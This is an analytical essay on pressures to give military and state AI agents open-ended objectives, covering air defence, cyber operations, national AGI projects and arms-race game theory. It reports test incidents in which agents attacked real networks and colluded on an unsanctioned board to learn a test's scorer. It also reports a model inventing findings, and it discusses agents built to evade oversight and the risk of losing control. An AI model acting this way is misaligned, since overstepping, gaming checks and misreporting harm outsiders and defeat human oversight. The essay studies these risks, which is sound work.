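Losing communications is the most direct reason to delegate more authority. The battery that hit the Tornado was operating on its own because its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States. It had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery, so its crew had a poor picture of the airspace when they decided to fire. A similar problem arises when a drone loses its radio link, or when the capital is destroyed and it is unclear who may launch nuclear weapons. In each case, somebody has to delegate more decisions in advance, but the mission can stay the same.

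Many simultaneous engagements can broaden a defense system's task. If 20 missiles are coming and a fleet has 15 interceptors, the system has to choose which ships to leave exposed. Its goal is now to lose as little of the fleet as possible, not just to shoot down a missile. A commander can still rank the ships beforehand, and the task ends when the raid does.

Planning at machine speed puts more strain on the limits on delegated authority. In *Agentic Warfare Is Here. Will America Be the First Mover?*, Jensen, Tadross and Strohmeyer (2025) imagine agents that continually study an adversary's weaknesses and revise war plans overnight. In their opening scene, an agent searching supply records notices odd commodity prices. Minutes later, a second agent alerts human planners and simultaneously prompts other systems to start "digital smokescreens" that hide what the United States is doing. The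 search has led to a deception operation that no human in the scene approves, although elsewhere in the article people choose among the agents' options. Two of the three authors disclose that they are executives at Scale AI, which sells AI to the Pentagon.

Of the pressures to delegate authority to machines, fear that a rival will decide faster is the most likely to have no natural end. A missile that appears 27 kilometres away and travels at 900 metres a second arrives in 30 seconds, and a defence that can reliably stop it in that time is fast enough. Competing planning staffs have no such fixed threshold, because the speed each side needs rises whenever the other gets faster. Jensen and colleagues warn that a rival's agents would outperform Western decision cycles of 24 to 72 hours. If the rival's staff reasons the same way, both sides will keep looking for human approvals to remove. Speed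 then becomes an open-ended objective for each organization, even if every agent it uses has a bounded mission.

### The doctrine of April 2026

The Pentagon now cites this fear as a possible reason for full autonomy. In April 2026 it approved a revision of its joint targeting doctrine, which sets out how US forces choose what to fire at. The document is not public, but Bloomberg reviewed it. In a new chapter on the future of targeting, the Pentagon expects a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also writes that the speed of future war and adversaries' advances in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A month earlier, in a memo described in Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026), the Pentagon had already called for faster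 AI-enabled decisions and closer links between sensors and weapons.

The doctrine also warns forces against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and says that AI-enhanced decisions raise serious moral and legal dilemmas. These call for unambiguous ethical guidelines, which the doctrine does not supply. An appendix says that automation cannot replace human thinking. The Pentagon told Bloomberg in reply that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Both the reply and the chapter may be accurate, because the reply describes current practice while the chapter describes a possible future.

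Under the doctrine, commanders remain responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of strikes in their area. The revision therefore concerns how much the machine does alone and does not call for a wider aim. It could still loosen a limit on when tasks begin. An incoming missile starts a defensive engagement, but an AI system that initiates a strike helps decide when to start.

Patriot's history also suggests that human monitoring is the least trustworthy part of the arrangement. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, described a Patriot crew's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley concludes that people are very poor at this kind of supervision. In *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle*, Lieutenant Colonel Fecteau sees a related risk in targeting today, that operators increasingly confirm a model's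 reasoning instead of challenging it.

Chinese officers have written about the same pressure. In a 2016 article, Chen Hanghui of the Nanjing Army Command College predicted that combat would speed up until it reached a "singularity", when the human brain could no longer keep up and people would have to give much of the decision-making to machines. The government was more guarded in its 2019 defence white paper, whose official English version says only that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". Chen's article was one officer's forecast about who would make decisions, not about how broad the machines' aims should be. But an American planner could easily read it as a plan, and a Chinese planner could read the new US chapter the same way.

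### Could machines start a flash war?

If both sides remove human approvals, their machines might react to each other before anyone can step in. Paul Scharre, who worked on autonomy policy at the Pentagon, warned in Foreign Policy (2018) of a "flash war", by analogy with the 2010 stock-market crash. On the day of the crash, an investment firm's program began selling 75,000 stock-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. US regulators later found that the program set its pace by the volume of trading and ignored the price. Fast trading algorithms passed the contracts back and forth, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster. An automatic safeguard then stopped trading in the contract for five seconds, and the price began to recover.

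In a flash war, each side's systems would treat the other's automatic responses as attacks and respond in turn. Price, Walker and Wiley (2018) describe a fictional history in which such a spiral leads the United States and China into a limited nuclear exchange, although neither has deployed fully autonomous weapons.

In some ways war would be worse than the market. Scharre points out that battlefields have no circuit breakers. Militaries also couldn't undo the sinking of a ship the way exchanges cancelled many of the most distorted trades of that day.

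In other ways the analogy exaggerates the danger. A trade takes effect almost instantly and changes the price for every other algorithm, but weapons have to be in range, take time to arrive, and can run out. Two ships with Phalanx guns can sail near each other without exchanging fire, because each gun fires only at things approaching its own ship. A spiral needs automatic counter-attack as well as automatic defence, and armed forces can automate defence without automating counter-attack. CNA's *AI and Autonomy in War* argues more broadly that common fears about such weapons neglect the larger process in which militaries use force, and judges the real risk to be low. That process does offer protection, but in 2003 its air routes, identification codes and communications all failed along with the Patriot battery.

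The program that set off the 2010 crash had a fixed amount to sell and would stop once it had sold it, but it had no limit on the price it would accept. A flash war could likewise begin between agents whose missions have an end but no limit on the damage they may do. Computer networks are the domain of conflict most like the market, because an attack there can arrive in milliseconds and uses no ammunition.

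## Cyber operations and intelligence work

A state's hackers have useful work every day, in peacetime as well as in war, whereas a missile battery has nothing to do until a target appears. This makes it harder to say when an agent working on computer networks has done enough.

### Work that is never finished

Breaking into a well-defended network can take months, so cyber operations usually begin long before anyone orders an attack. A service that waits for a crisis may be too late. In February 2024, US agencies announced that a Chinese state group known as Volt Typhoon had kept access to some American infrastructure networks for at least five years. They judged that it was preparing to disrupt those networks in a conflict. Another foothold is nearly always worth having, even if no current plan requires it. A service would therefore naturally tell an AI agent to get into as many of the adversary's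 networks as possible, which is an open-ended objective.

Spying has no natural end, unlike a mission to bomb a bridge, because emails stolen from one account usually point to several other accounts worth breaking into. A former US intelligence official told the Washington Post in 2013 that General Keith Alexander, then head of the National Security Agency (NSA), preferred collecting the whole haystack to looking for a single needle in it.

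Mistakes also do the attacker less harm. If an air force bombs the wrong building, its government has to explain the ruins. An agent in the wrong network may go unnoticed for months, and the government can deny responsibility when someone does notice. This deniability lowers $L$, the harm to the state itself from a loss of control in the two-state game. Secret access also worsens the security dilemma, because a network's owner can't tell whether an intruder is watching for signs of an attack or preparing one.

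Intelligence work has no inherent limit, but politics has sometimes imposed one. After Edward Snowden leaked NSA documents in 2013, Congress ended the agency's bulk collection of Americans' phone records. But it acted only because of the leak and did not restrict most foreign collection.

### Does "persistent" mean unlimited?

In 2018, US Cyber Command, which runs the military's network operations, adopted a doctrine called *persistent engagement*. Its teams continually confront adversaries in cyberspace instead of waiting to retaliate after a serious attack. Under the related idea of *defend forward*, they work outside American networks to disrupt attacks near their source. General Paul Nakasone, who then led both Cyber Command and the NSA, argued that the military could not defend its networks from inside them alone. In FCW's *Cyber Command takes the fight abroad* (2020), he denies that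 this approach would lead to all-out war.

The doctrine's stated goal is superiority, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff define in cyberspace as enough dominance for a force to operate reliably at a given time and place without prohibitive interference. A commander can meet that standard without seeking further dominance. The word "continuous" describes how long the contest lasts, not how much the military aims to gain from it. Coastguards, for example, patrol every day without trying to control as much sea as possible.

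Some operations under the doctrine have also been narrow in target, effect and duration. The Washington Post reported that Cyber Command cut off the internet access of the Internet Research Agency, a Russian disinformation company, on the day of the 2018 midterm elections. The block continued for about a day afterward, while officials counted votes.

The doctrine is much less clear about the combined effect of many operations. Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett, the scholars who did most to develop it, expect rivals to settle into an "agreed competition" below the level of armed conflict. This limits each operation, but many operations within that limit may together do more than anyone intended. Jason Healey of Columbia University warned in 2019 that adversaries might respond to forward defence with more aggression, which would then seem to justify more forward defence.

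Agents could make the total grow quickly. In its March 2026 cyber strategy, the White House promises to adopt agentic AI "in ways that securely scale network defense and disruption" (quoted in Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*). An officer would create an open-ended agent by giving it the aim of the whole campaign, but not by giving it only the election-day order.

### Why operators hold back

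State hackers have reason to seek less than the maximum access, because each use of a secret way into a network risks revealing it, and defenders who find it may close it everywhere. An agent told to maximize access might use up a rare tool on a minor ministry. In *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, a paper from the Army Cyber Institute at West Point, Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues (2026) point out that military operators have to decide when to expose a tool and whether a result is worth the risk of the victim identifying them. According to the paper, no current benchmark measures either kind of judgement.

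Operators can also damage relations with friendly countries. In 2016 Cyber Command planned to delete Islamic State propaganda from servers around the world, some of them in allied states. The Washington Post later reported that officials at the CIA, the State Department and the FBI wanted to notify those states first, for fear of losing their cooperation. An AI agent whose only aim was to remove as much propaganda as possible would treat a server in Germany the same as one in Syria.

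Cyber operations also need legal authority. From 2012, US operations likely to have significant consequences needed the president's approval. In 2018 President Trump allowed the defence secretary to approve more of them, although the Pentagon's general counsel, Paul Ney, later said that the new policy delegated "well-defined" authorities. Legal permission can cover many targets, as in British law, which provides for bulk warrants to interfere with devices overseas. But even a broad warrant has limits, and an agent that moves between networks can exceed them in seconds.

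### Stuxnet and NotPetya

The cyber weapon Stuxnet shows how much built-in limits matter. Security researchers discovered it in 2010, after it had damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. Journalists have traced it to the United States and Israel, neither of which has admitted responsibility. Analysts at the security company Symantec found that it sabotaged only systems with a particular configuration of industrial equipment. It also had a built-in end date of 24 June 2012. Even so, by September 2010 it had infected about 100,000 computers, roughly 40% of them outside Iran.

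Stuxnet thus kept to its limits on target, effect and time but spread far beyond its intended area. The stray copies did little harm because the program checked for its target without needing an operator. But they gave outsiders plenty of samples to study, which is a serious failure for a secret operation.

The US and British governments say that Russian military intelligence released the NotPetya malware against Ukraine in June 2017. It had no effective limit on its spread and copied itself to companies around the world. It looked like ransomware, but victims who paid could not get their files back. It crippled the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Merck, and even hit the Russian oil company Rosneft. A White House estimate, which former homeland security adviser Tom Bossert confirmed to Wired, put the total damage at more than $10 billion.

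Outsiders do not know whether the Russian officers misjudged how far the attack would spread or didn't mind. The United States imposed sanctions and indicted six officers in 2020, but their unit kept attacking Ukraine. A government that faces such light consequences has little reason to demand better limits next time.

Both weapons followed fixed instructions, while an agent chooses its own steps. A target check like Stuxnet's would restrain an agent only if the agent could not alter or bypass it.

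### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first detailed public account of state hackers using agents. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002, used Claude against about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The operators persuaded Claude to take part by claiming to work for security firms that were testing defences.

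Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, from surveying and breaking into networks to sorting stolen data by intelligence value. People chose the targets and decided when to move from surveying a network to breaking in, whether to use stolen credentials to go further, and what data to take. In one sequence, one to four hours of work by Claude required two to ten minutes of a person's time.

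Dotterrer and colleagues describe this as a fully automated, self-directed attack, which goes beyond Anthropic's account. The operators left most of the work to Claude but made the decisions that widened the operation themselves. They may have had little choice, because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, so people had to check its results. More reliable agents would remove that reason for checking, but the operators would still want to choose their targets.

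The group also seems to have passed its access on to other teams once it had the intelligence it wanted. Each agent's foothold remained available for new tasks after the original one ended.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes people in a similar role in the cases that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They still set the targets and reviewed what the agents took, but agents now did most of the work in between. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian state espionage, mainly pursued Ukrainian officials and drone technology. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. The group may have had a specific use for those records, but cheap agents also let an intelligence service collect data it has no plan to use.

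Anthropic can see only what passes through its own models, so these cases may not be typical. It would not see an intelligence service that runs its own model on its own computers, and such a service might give its AI agents more freedom.

### Tests that reached real networks

In 2026 several AI laboratories found that their own agents had attacked outsiders during tests. In the largest incident, in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. An investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that their main purpose seemed to be to learn how the test's scorer worked, so that they could do well on the limited task they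 had been given.

Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organizations since April, during tests that it had misconfigured. Malicious software from one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026) reports that agents also broke into Australian government computers without being instructed to attack anything.

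An agent in a misconfigured test may attack a real target because it mistakes the target for a simulated one. This explanation fits less well with the UK AI Security Institute's replay of its own incident, in which telling Mythos 5 that its target was real did not reduce the attacks.

Incidents alone do not show how often agents overreach, because nobody reports the runs in which nothing happened. In September, the institute reported the rate of one kind of overreach in simulated runs of a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable model on the market, with the company's cyber filters switched off. The model completed an unrequested software supply-chain attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

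The missing filters make these figures more relevant to a state buyer, because the public version of Astra refuses advanced cyber requests and a military hacking unit would need one that doesn't. Suppose that real missions carried the same risk, that each is worth $V$, and that an overreach costs the state $L$. With overreach probability $p$, using the agent pays only if

$$L < \frac{V}{p}.$$

The limit is about 16 times the value of the mission for the older model and 3.4 times for Astra. The loss from exposing a few long-held footholds could easily exceed Astra's limit. Over ten independent missions, the chance of at least one overreach would be about 48% with the older model and 97% with Astra. Real missions may be much less tempting than the simulation, or more tempting.

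Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorized scope in internal tests. Cautious commanders have good reason to avoid a model that a company under heavy commercial pressure won't sell to the public. Others might still want it, because agents able to escape their makers' controls could probably get into an enemy's network as well.

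### What the US Army has asked for

*The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) describes documents that US Army Cyber Command sent to possible contractors for a programme codenamed ECHOTRIBBLE. The Army wants agents that find their own way through an adversary's networks and "neutralize" targets by disabling or deleting them. Its partner in the programme, a defence nonprofit, specifies that the agent "must operate with minimal human oversight". The agent should also be able to copy itself to other devices, and should report back as little as possible and erase itself when finished. *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Army has chosen a bid, but it is unclear whether a working version exists.

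This demands much more independence, but the aim still has limits. Operators can set triggers that determine what and where the agent attacks, the Army has defined the effect, and the mission ends when the agent destroys itself. The route is the least constrained part of the mission. In Tom's Hardware's *US Army reportedly developing program that would deploy AI agents*, Hyrum Anderson, who runs an AI security firm, asks whether an agent might disable an American water utility along the way because the adversary has hidden its own control system there.

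Stealth makes this problem worse because the features that hide an operation from the enemy also hide any overreach from the people responsible for it. Controllability is the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action, and a commander can monitor little of what an agent does if it rarely reports. Once the agent has erased itself, investigators may also be unable to reconstruct what it did.

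The Army posted its request for proposals on 16 July, the day Hugging Face disclosed that it had been attacked. The laboratories' incidents were well known by early October, but they did not deter the Army, whose evaluators were still assessing bids. Brandon Pugh, its principal cyber adviser, told a conference that month that the service could not shy away from the technology "because of potential fears", since adversaries would use it anyway. Dotterrer and colleagues similarly describe a choice between deploying agents that nobody can properly oversee and delaying while adversaries face no comparable constraint. But the Chinese operators in Anthropic's account kept constraints because they needed them to run the operation.

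Army Cyber Command is more careful with the agents it already uses. Its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, says in MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) that a human is in the loop for all of their work and that people check it daily. He says in *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) that none of the agents has strayed so far, but he plans to reduce the guardrails step by step as they learn. A clean record under daily checks is weak evidence of how the agents would behave without those checks, and an agent built to stay silent inside an enemy network could not be checked this way.

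## Proposals for national projects to reach AGI first

ECHOTRIBBLE would give the US Army one kind of agent for one kind of job. Since 2024, some American writers and officials have called for a much larger effort, a national project to build AGI before China does. Many of them expect AGI to lead quickly to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work, and think whoever has it first could dominate everyone else. A government that believes this has a very strong reason to seek as much advantage as it can. Whether it would also adopt an open-ended objective depends on what it counts as winning.

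### How far ahead is enough

The best-known case for such a project is *Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay series by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He predicts that superintelligence will become America's most important national defence project, according to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). In one of the essays, *The Free World Must Prevail*, he compares the effect of superintelligence to the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition with a 20- to 30-year technological lead destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, because billions of automated scientists would do decades of weapons research in a few years. He expects that the leader could destroy even a rival's nuclear forces.

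Aschenbrenner proposes a way to end the race. He wants the United States and its allies to hold a lead of, say, two years, and to spend part of it on safety, for example by pausing for six months during the period when AI systems are rapidly improving their successors. A two-month lead would be too short for that pause. Under his plan, once an American victory was clear, the United States would offer China a deal in which it promised not to interfere in China's affairs and shared the peaceful benefits, and China accepted rules on safety and on the spread of the technology.

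This would end the race but hardly limit the advantage. Because a lead is relative, the United States would have to keep advancing to hold it, and it would need military superiority afterwards to enforce the deal. Aschenbrenner also doesn't explain how anyone would know that victory was clear. Governments can badly misjudge a rival's strength, as Americans did over the missile gap. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, object that he seems to assume both that China would not start a preventive war and that the United States could then either intimidate Beijing or disarm it with acceptable losses.

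In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a similar project its top recommendation. In its *2024 Report to Congress*, the 12 commissioners unanimously call for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. They want multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and they want the defence secretary to give the project a "DX rating", which obliges suppliers to fill its orders before others.

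The commissioners do not make clear when the mission of "acquiring" AGI would be complete. They define AGI both as AI that at least equals human abilities in every cognitive domain and as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A system might match most people years before it outdid the best mathematicians. As Rendall and colleagues note, a few researchers believe AGI has already arrived, while experts surveyed in 2023 gave even odds that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. The commissioners also tie the pace and scale of the work to "the goal of U.S. AGI leadership", which has no fixed end point.

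A year later the government launched a national AI project with a different purpose. In the executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), President Trump describes "a race for global technology dominance" and compares the effort to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. But he assigns the Department of Energy the fairly ordinary work of combining federal data and supercomputers into a platform on which AI agents test hypotheses and automate research. The order gave the department 60 days to list at least 20 problems in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and semiconductors, and 270 days to try to demonstrate the platform on one of them. Officials review the list every year and report on measurable results.

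The order launching the Genesis Mission does not mention AGI. The Department of Energy aims to double the productivity and impact of research (McKenzie, 2025, *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI*). This goal is ambitious but finite, so the mission's tasks are bounded, but its mandate is open-ended because it has no end date.

### An organization's mandate and a machine's objective

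An organization with a permanent purpose can still give its AI agents tasks that end. A fire brigade protects a city indefinitely, but each call-out ends when the fire is out. Similarly, Genesis could run for 50 years and give its agents only limited tasks, such as finding a better battery material. Conversely, a project that closed once it delivered AGI could leave behind a system instructed to keep the country ahead indefinitely.

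A mandate to stay ahead could still influence what engineers build. Engineers judged by the size of their lead will want agents that speed up AI research, and the goal "make the next model better" has no stopping point. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) expect that a superintelligence meant to give a decisive military advantage would probably be a goal-directed agent able to act on its own. Racing to meet deadlines also draws people and computers away from research on controlling AI, so even an agent given a carefully limited goal may have learned a different one in training.

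Fear also changes how much risk officials accept. In a passage of *Superintelligence Strategy* that Rendall and colleagues quote, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". They warn that officials who cannot bear to fall behind might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control.

People can break this chain at several points. An agency that pays for solutions to listed problems, as Genesis does, gives its engineers reason to build tools for those problems. Congress can attach conditions to each year's money. A government can also use a lead to be more cautious, as Aschenbrenner hopes and as the race model of Armstrong and colleagues predicts when the leader knows how far ahead it is. Competitors sometimes stop, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. A secret state project would be harder to stop, though, because few outsiders would know enough to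 object.

### The Manhattan Project without Germany

The atomic bomb project of the Second World War is the model for these proposals, and it shows how a project can outlast its original reason. Refugee physicists urged the United States to act because they feared a German bomb. In November 1944, the American intelligence mission Alsos seized scientific papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was far from having one. Germany surrendered in May 1945, ten weeks before the first American test.

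The Manhattan Project did not slow down after Germany surrendered. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the Los Alamos laboratory, testified in 1954 that his staff never worked harder to speed things up than between the German surrender and the bombing of Japan. Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left the project on grounds of conscience once the German threat had faded. He recalled hearing General Leslie Groves, the project's head, say in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat published this recollection four decades later, so it is weak evidence of official policy.

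The United States also had a more immediate reason to continue, since it was still at war with Japan. The committee overseeing the project had discussed a Japanese fleet as a possible first target as early as May 1943. The project had a bounded task, to deliver a usable bomb during the war, and completed it in August 1945. After that, American weapons production had no comparable endpoint. The stockpile grew from nine bombs in 1946 to about 300 in 1950 and more than 31,000 in 1967, with the Soviet Union as the new justification. An AGI project founded on fear of China could likewise continue for other reasons if China turned out to be far behind.

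But the comparison covers only how such projects are organized. A bomb had no aims of its own, however broad the government's aims became, whereas an AI agent pursues some version of its makers' objective when it is used.

The bomb's makers also had a clearer idea of the risk they would accept. Some of them worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Katzke and Futerman quote the physicist Arthur Compton, who said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. According to the novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed Compton in 1959, he would have stopped if the odds had been worse than about three in a million. The physicists could settle the question by calculation, but nobody knows how to calculate the risk of losing control of a superintelligence, so officials can believe whatever estimate suits their deadline.

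### Rivals who would sabotage the leader

Hendrycks and colleagues think rivals would try to sabotage a national project rather than let it reach AGI first. If the leading country succeeded, its rivals would be at its mercy, and if it lost control of its AI, everyone would be in danger. The rivals would start with covert operations to spoil training runs and go as far as attacking data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues call this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that discourages nuclear war, and believe it already describes relations between the leading AI powers.

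Under MAIM, the threat of sabotage by other states would limit how far a national project could go. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish "subnuclear dominance", which leaves other states' nuclear deterrents intact, from a "strategic monopoly", which removes that protection and lets the winner decide its rivals' fate. They want countries to compete in military AI and chip-making but expect a bid for monopoly to provoke sabotage. If they are right, a prudent project would stop well short of the victory that Aschenbrenner describes.

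This ceiling would hold only if rivals could detect a bid for monopoly and stop it. A data centre serving ordinary customers may look much like one training a superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues doubt that governments will take superintelligence seriously before they have concrete evidence. They also question whether cyberattacks would be enough to stop a rival, and find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's apparently harmless research. But they don't rule out war, since the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and they think it would be more likely if the rival's AI was visibly improving itself.

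The doubters have some historical support. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It never did, and China tested a bomb in 1964. To make deterrence more dependable, they recommend clear escalation ladders, transparency about data centres, and building those centres far from cities.

Aschenbrenner also foresees the danger of sabotage, and proposes his deal partly to prevent it. But he would delay the offer until victory was clear, and a rival that expects to lose has good reason to attack before then.

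### A race that its own premises defeat

Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, the racers' premises that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and act to survive. They argue that racing is self-defeating if these premises hold.

A rival would then see the project as a threat to its existence, and they find only three ways the leader could avoid a serious risk of war. The rival might not have grasped what superintelligence means, but then there is no race to win. The leader might keep its progress secret, but its energy use, supply chains and researchers would probably give it away. Or the rival might expect to win, which means the race is close and the leader has no spare time for safety. Better security doesn't solve the problem, because a rival that can't keep up by stealing the research may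 attack instead.

If these premises hold, loss of control is also more likely and more damaging. A superintelligence would have to improve very suddenly to overwhelm every other army and AI system before others could catch up, which leaves little time to develop controls. It could also defeat the forces of the country that built it. Even if the controls worked, the few people in charge would have an overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens and could use it to end the democracy the project was meant to defend.

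Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their illustration, each gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and the one left behind gets 0. If $q$ is the chance that the rival races, holding back is better when

$$10(1-q) > 2(1-q) + q, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q < \tfrac{8}{9}.$$

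With these figures, a state should hold back unless it is at least 89% sure that its rival is racing. But this threshold depends heavily on the mild penalty for being left behind. If being at a rival's mercy is worth −50 instead of 0, the threshold falls to about 14%, so a fairly small suspicion is enough to start the race.

They also give an example of how a frightened government might reason. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If American leaders consider both outcomes equally fatal, they will build it. Inspections that reduced the chance of China building it to below 10% would reverse the decision, so verification would not have to be perfect.

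Aschenbrenner thinks a safety treaty is "fanciful". He argues that a state that secretly builds extra warheads gains little when both sides already have thousands, but one that gets a few months ahead on superintelligence might win everything. Katzke and Futerman reply that a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and would be separate from the rest of the economy. They note that arms control has worked before under these conditions.

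That reply looked stronger in 2024 than it does now. The most capable models are commercial products, and coding agents are already crucial to AI engineering, as Rendall and colleagues observe. They add that better algorithms may eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

The critique applies only to a race for a sudden, decisive advantage. A government that expects AI's benefits to arrive gradually can try to stay ahead in technology generally, and Katzke and Futerman think it can do so without racing to superintelligence.

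### China's published aims

Chinese government documents set ambitious targets, but mostly for industry and the use of AI. The *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), issued by the State Council, China's cabinet, aims for a world-leading level in AI by 2030 and a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. The State Council's "AI Plus" guidelines of August 2025 focus on adoption and aim for AI devices and agents to exceed 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Most of these targets are numerical, but "world-leading" depends on what other countries achieve.

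There are hints of wider interest in AGI in China. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, told officials to attach importance to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the government also called for AI to remain under human control and urged major powers to be prudent about military uses.

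A secret project would not appear in public documents, but Rendall and colleagues also see no obvious sign in China's public behaviour that it is trying to reach superintelligence first. They note that much of the lobbying that promotes the idea of a race in America comes from the technology industry. Washington has not consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may still feel compelled to race if Americans keep insisting that a race is under way.

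### The accord, the force and the dialogue

In September 2026, Trump was still proclaiming "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). The same month, his administration took its first joint steps with the AI companies and with China to manage the risks of superintelligence.

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. An external auditor could notice if a lab gave its agents unlimited aims, but a company could follow all of these measures and still try to build superintelligence first.

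Trump also promised to name someone to oversee the accord. On 4 October he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a new "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reported. Clayton can draw on secret information about rivals' programmes, which might correct a mistaken belief that a gap exists. He also leads agencies that have their own uses for powerful AI agents, so he may find it hard to supervise neutrally.

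The agreement with China came slightly earlier, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping. On 25 September, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the Chinese government's statement calls the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The channel could help if an agent escaped from one country's laboratory and attacked the other's networks, because its owners could quickly explain that they had not ordered the attack. The announcement did not limit either side's development of AI. The two governments are due to hold their next exchange by November.

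## Predictable to commanders, unpredictable to the enemy

Commanders want to know in advance what an AI agent will do, because they have other forces nearby and must answer for the results. But an enemy who can also predict the agent's actions can lay an ambush. This looks like a military argument for open-ended objectives, since an agent that might do anything is hard to prepare for.

But people can try to predict three different things about an agent: its aim, such as silencing four radars; the set of actions it may take, such as jamming the radars or firing missiles at them within one coastal sector; and the particular action it will choose this time. A commander needs to know the aim and the permitted actions, but can surprise the enemy as long as the enemy can't foresee the choice. In June 1944 the German high command knew that the Allies were about to invade France, but it expected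 the main attack near Calais and kept strong forces there for weeks after the landings in Normandy.

### Two routes to a target

Suppose a commander has approved two routes an agent can use to attack, and the enemy can defend only one. An attack on an undefended route gains 3 if it is the richer route and 1 if it is the poorer. An attack on a defended route gains nothing.

| | Enemy defends the richer route | Enemy defends the poorer route |
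|---|---|---|
| **Agent takes the richer route** | 0 | 3 |
| **Agent takes the poorer route** | 1 | 0 |

If the agent always takes the richer route, an enemy who foresees this will defend it and the agent will gain nothing. Always taking the poorer route fails in the same way. Now let the agent take the richer route with probability $p$. It gains $1-p$ on average if the enemy defends the richer route and $3p$ if the enemy defends the poorer one. A well-informed enemy will hold it to the lower of these figures, so the agent does best when they are equal:

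$$1 - p = 3p, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \tfrac{1}{4}.$$

The agent should choose its route at random, taking the more valuable one a quarter of the time, which gains it 0.75 on average whatever the enemy does. Game theorists call this a mixed strategy. The average stays at 0.75 even if the enemy knows the agent's orders, the value of each route and the odds, as long as each random choice stays secret. The commander approved both routes, so choosing between them at random does not reduce the commander's control.

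Police at Los Angeles International Airport began using this principle in 2007. Their ARMOR software randomly chooses where to set up vehicle checkpoints and when to run dog patrols, with a higher chance of covering more valuable targets. The police were willing to carry out every schedule it can produce.

The agent has to choose each route with the right probability. If it has learned in training to prefer the richer route and takes it 60% of the time, it will average only 0.4 against an enemy who has noticed. An enemy could discover this habit by watching enough missions or by stealing a copy of the agent. It is safer to have the agent estimate what each route is worth and a separate random-number generator make the final choice.

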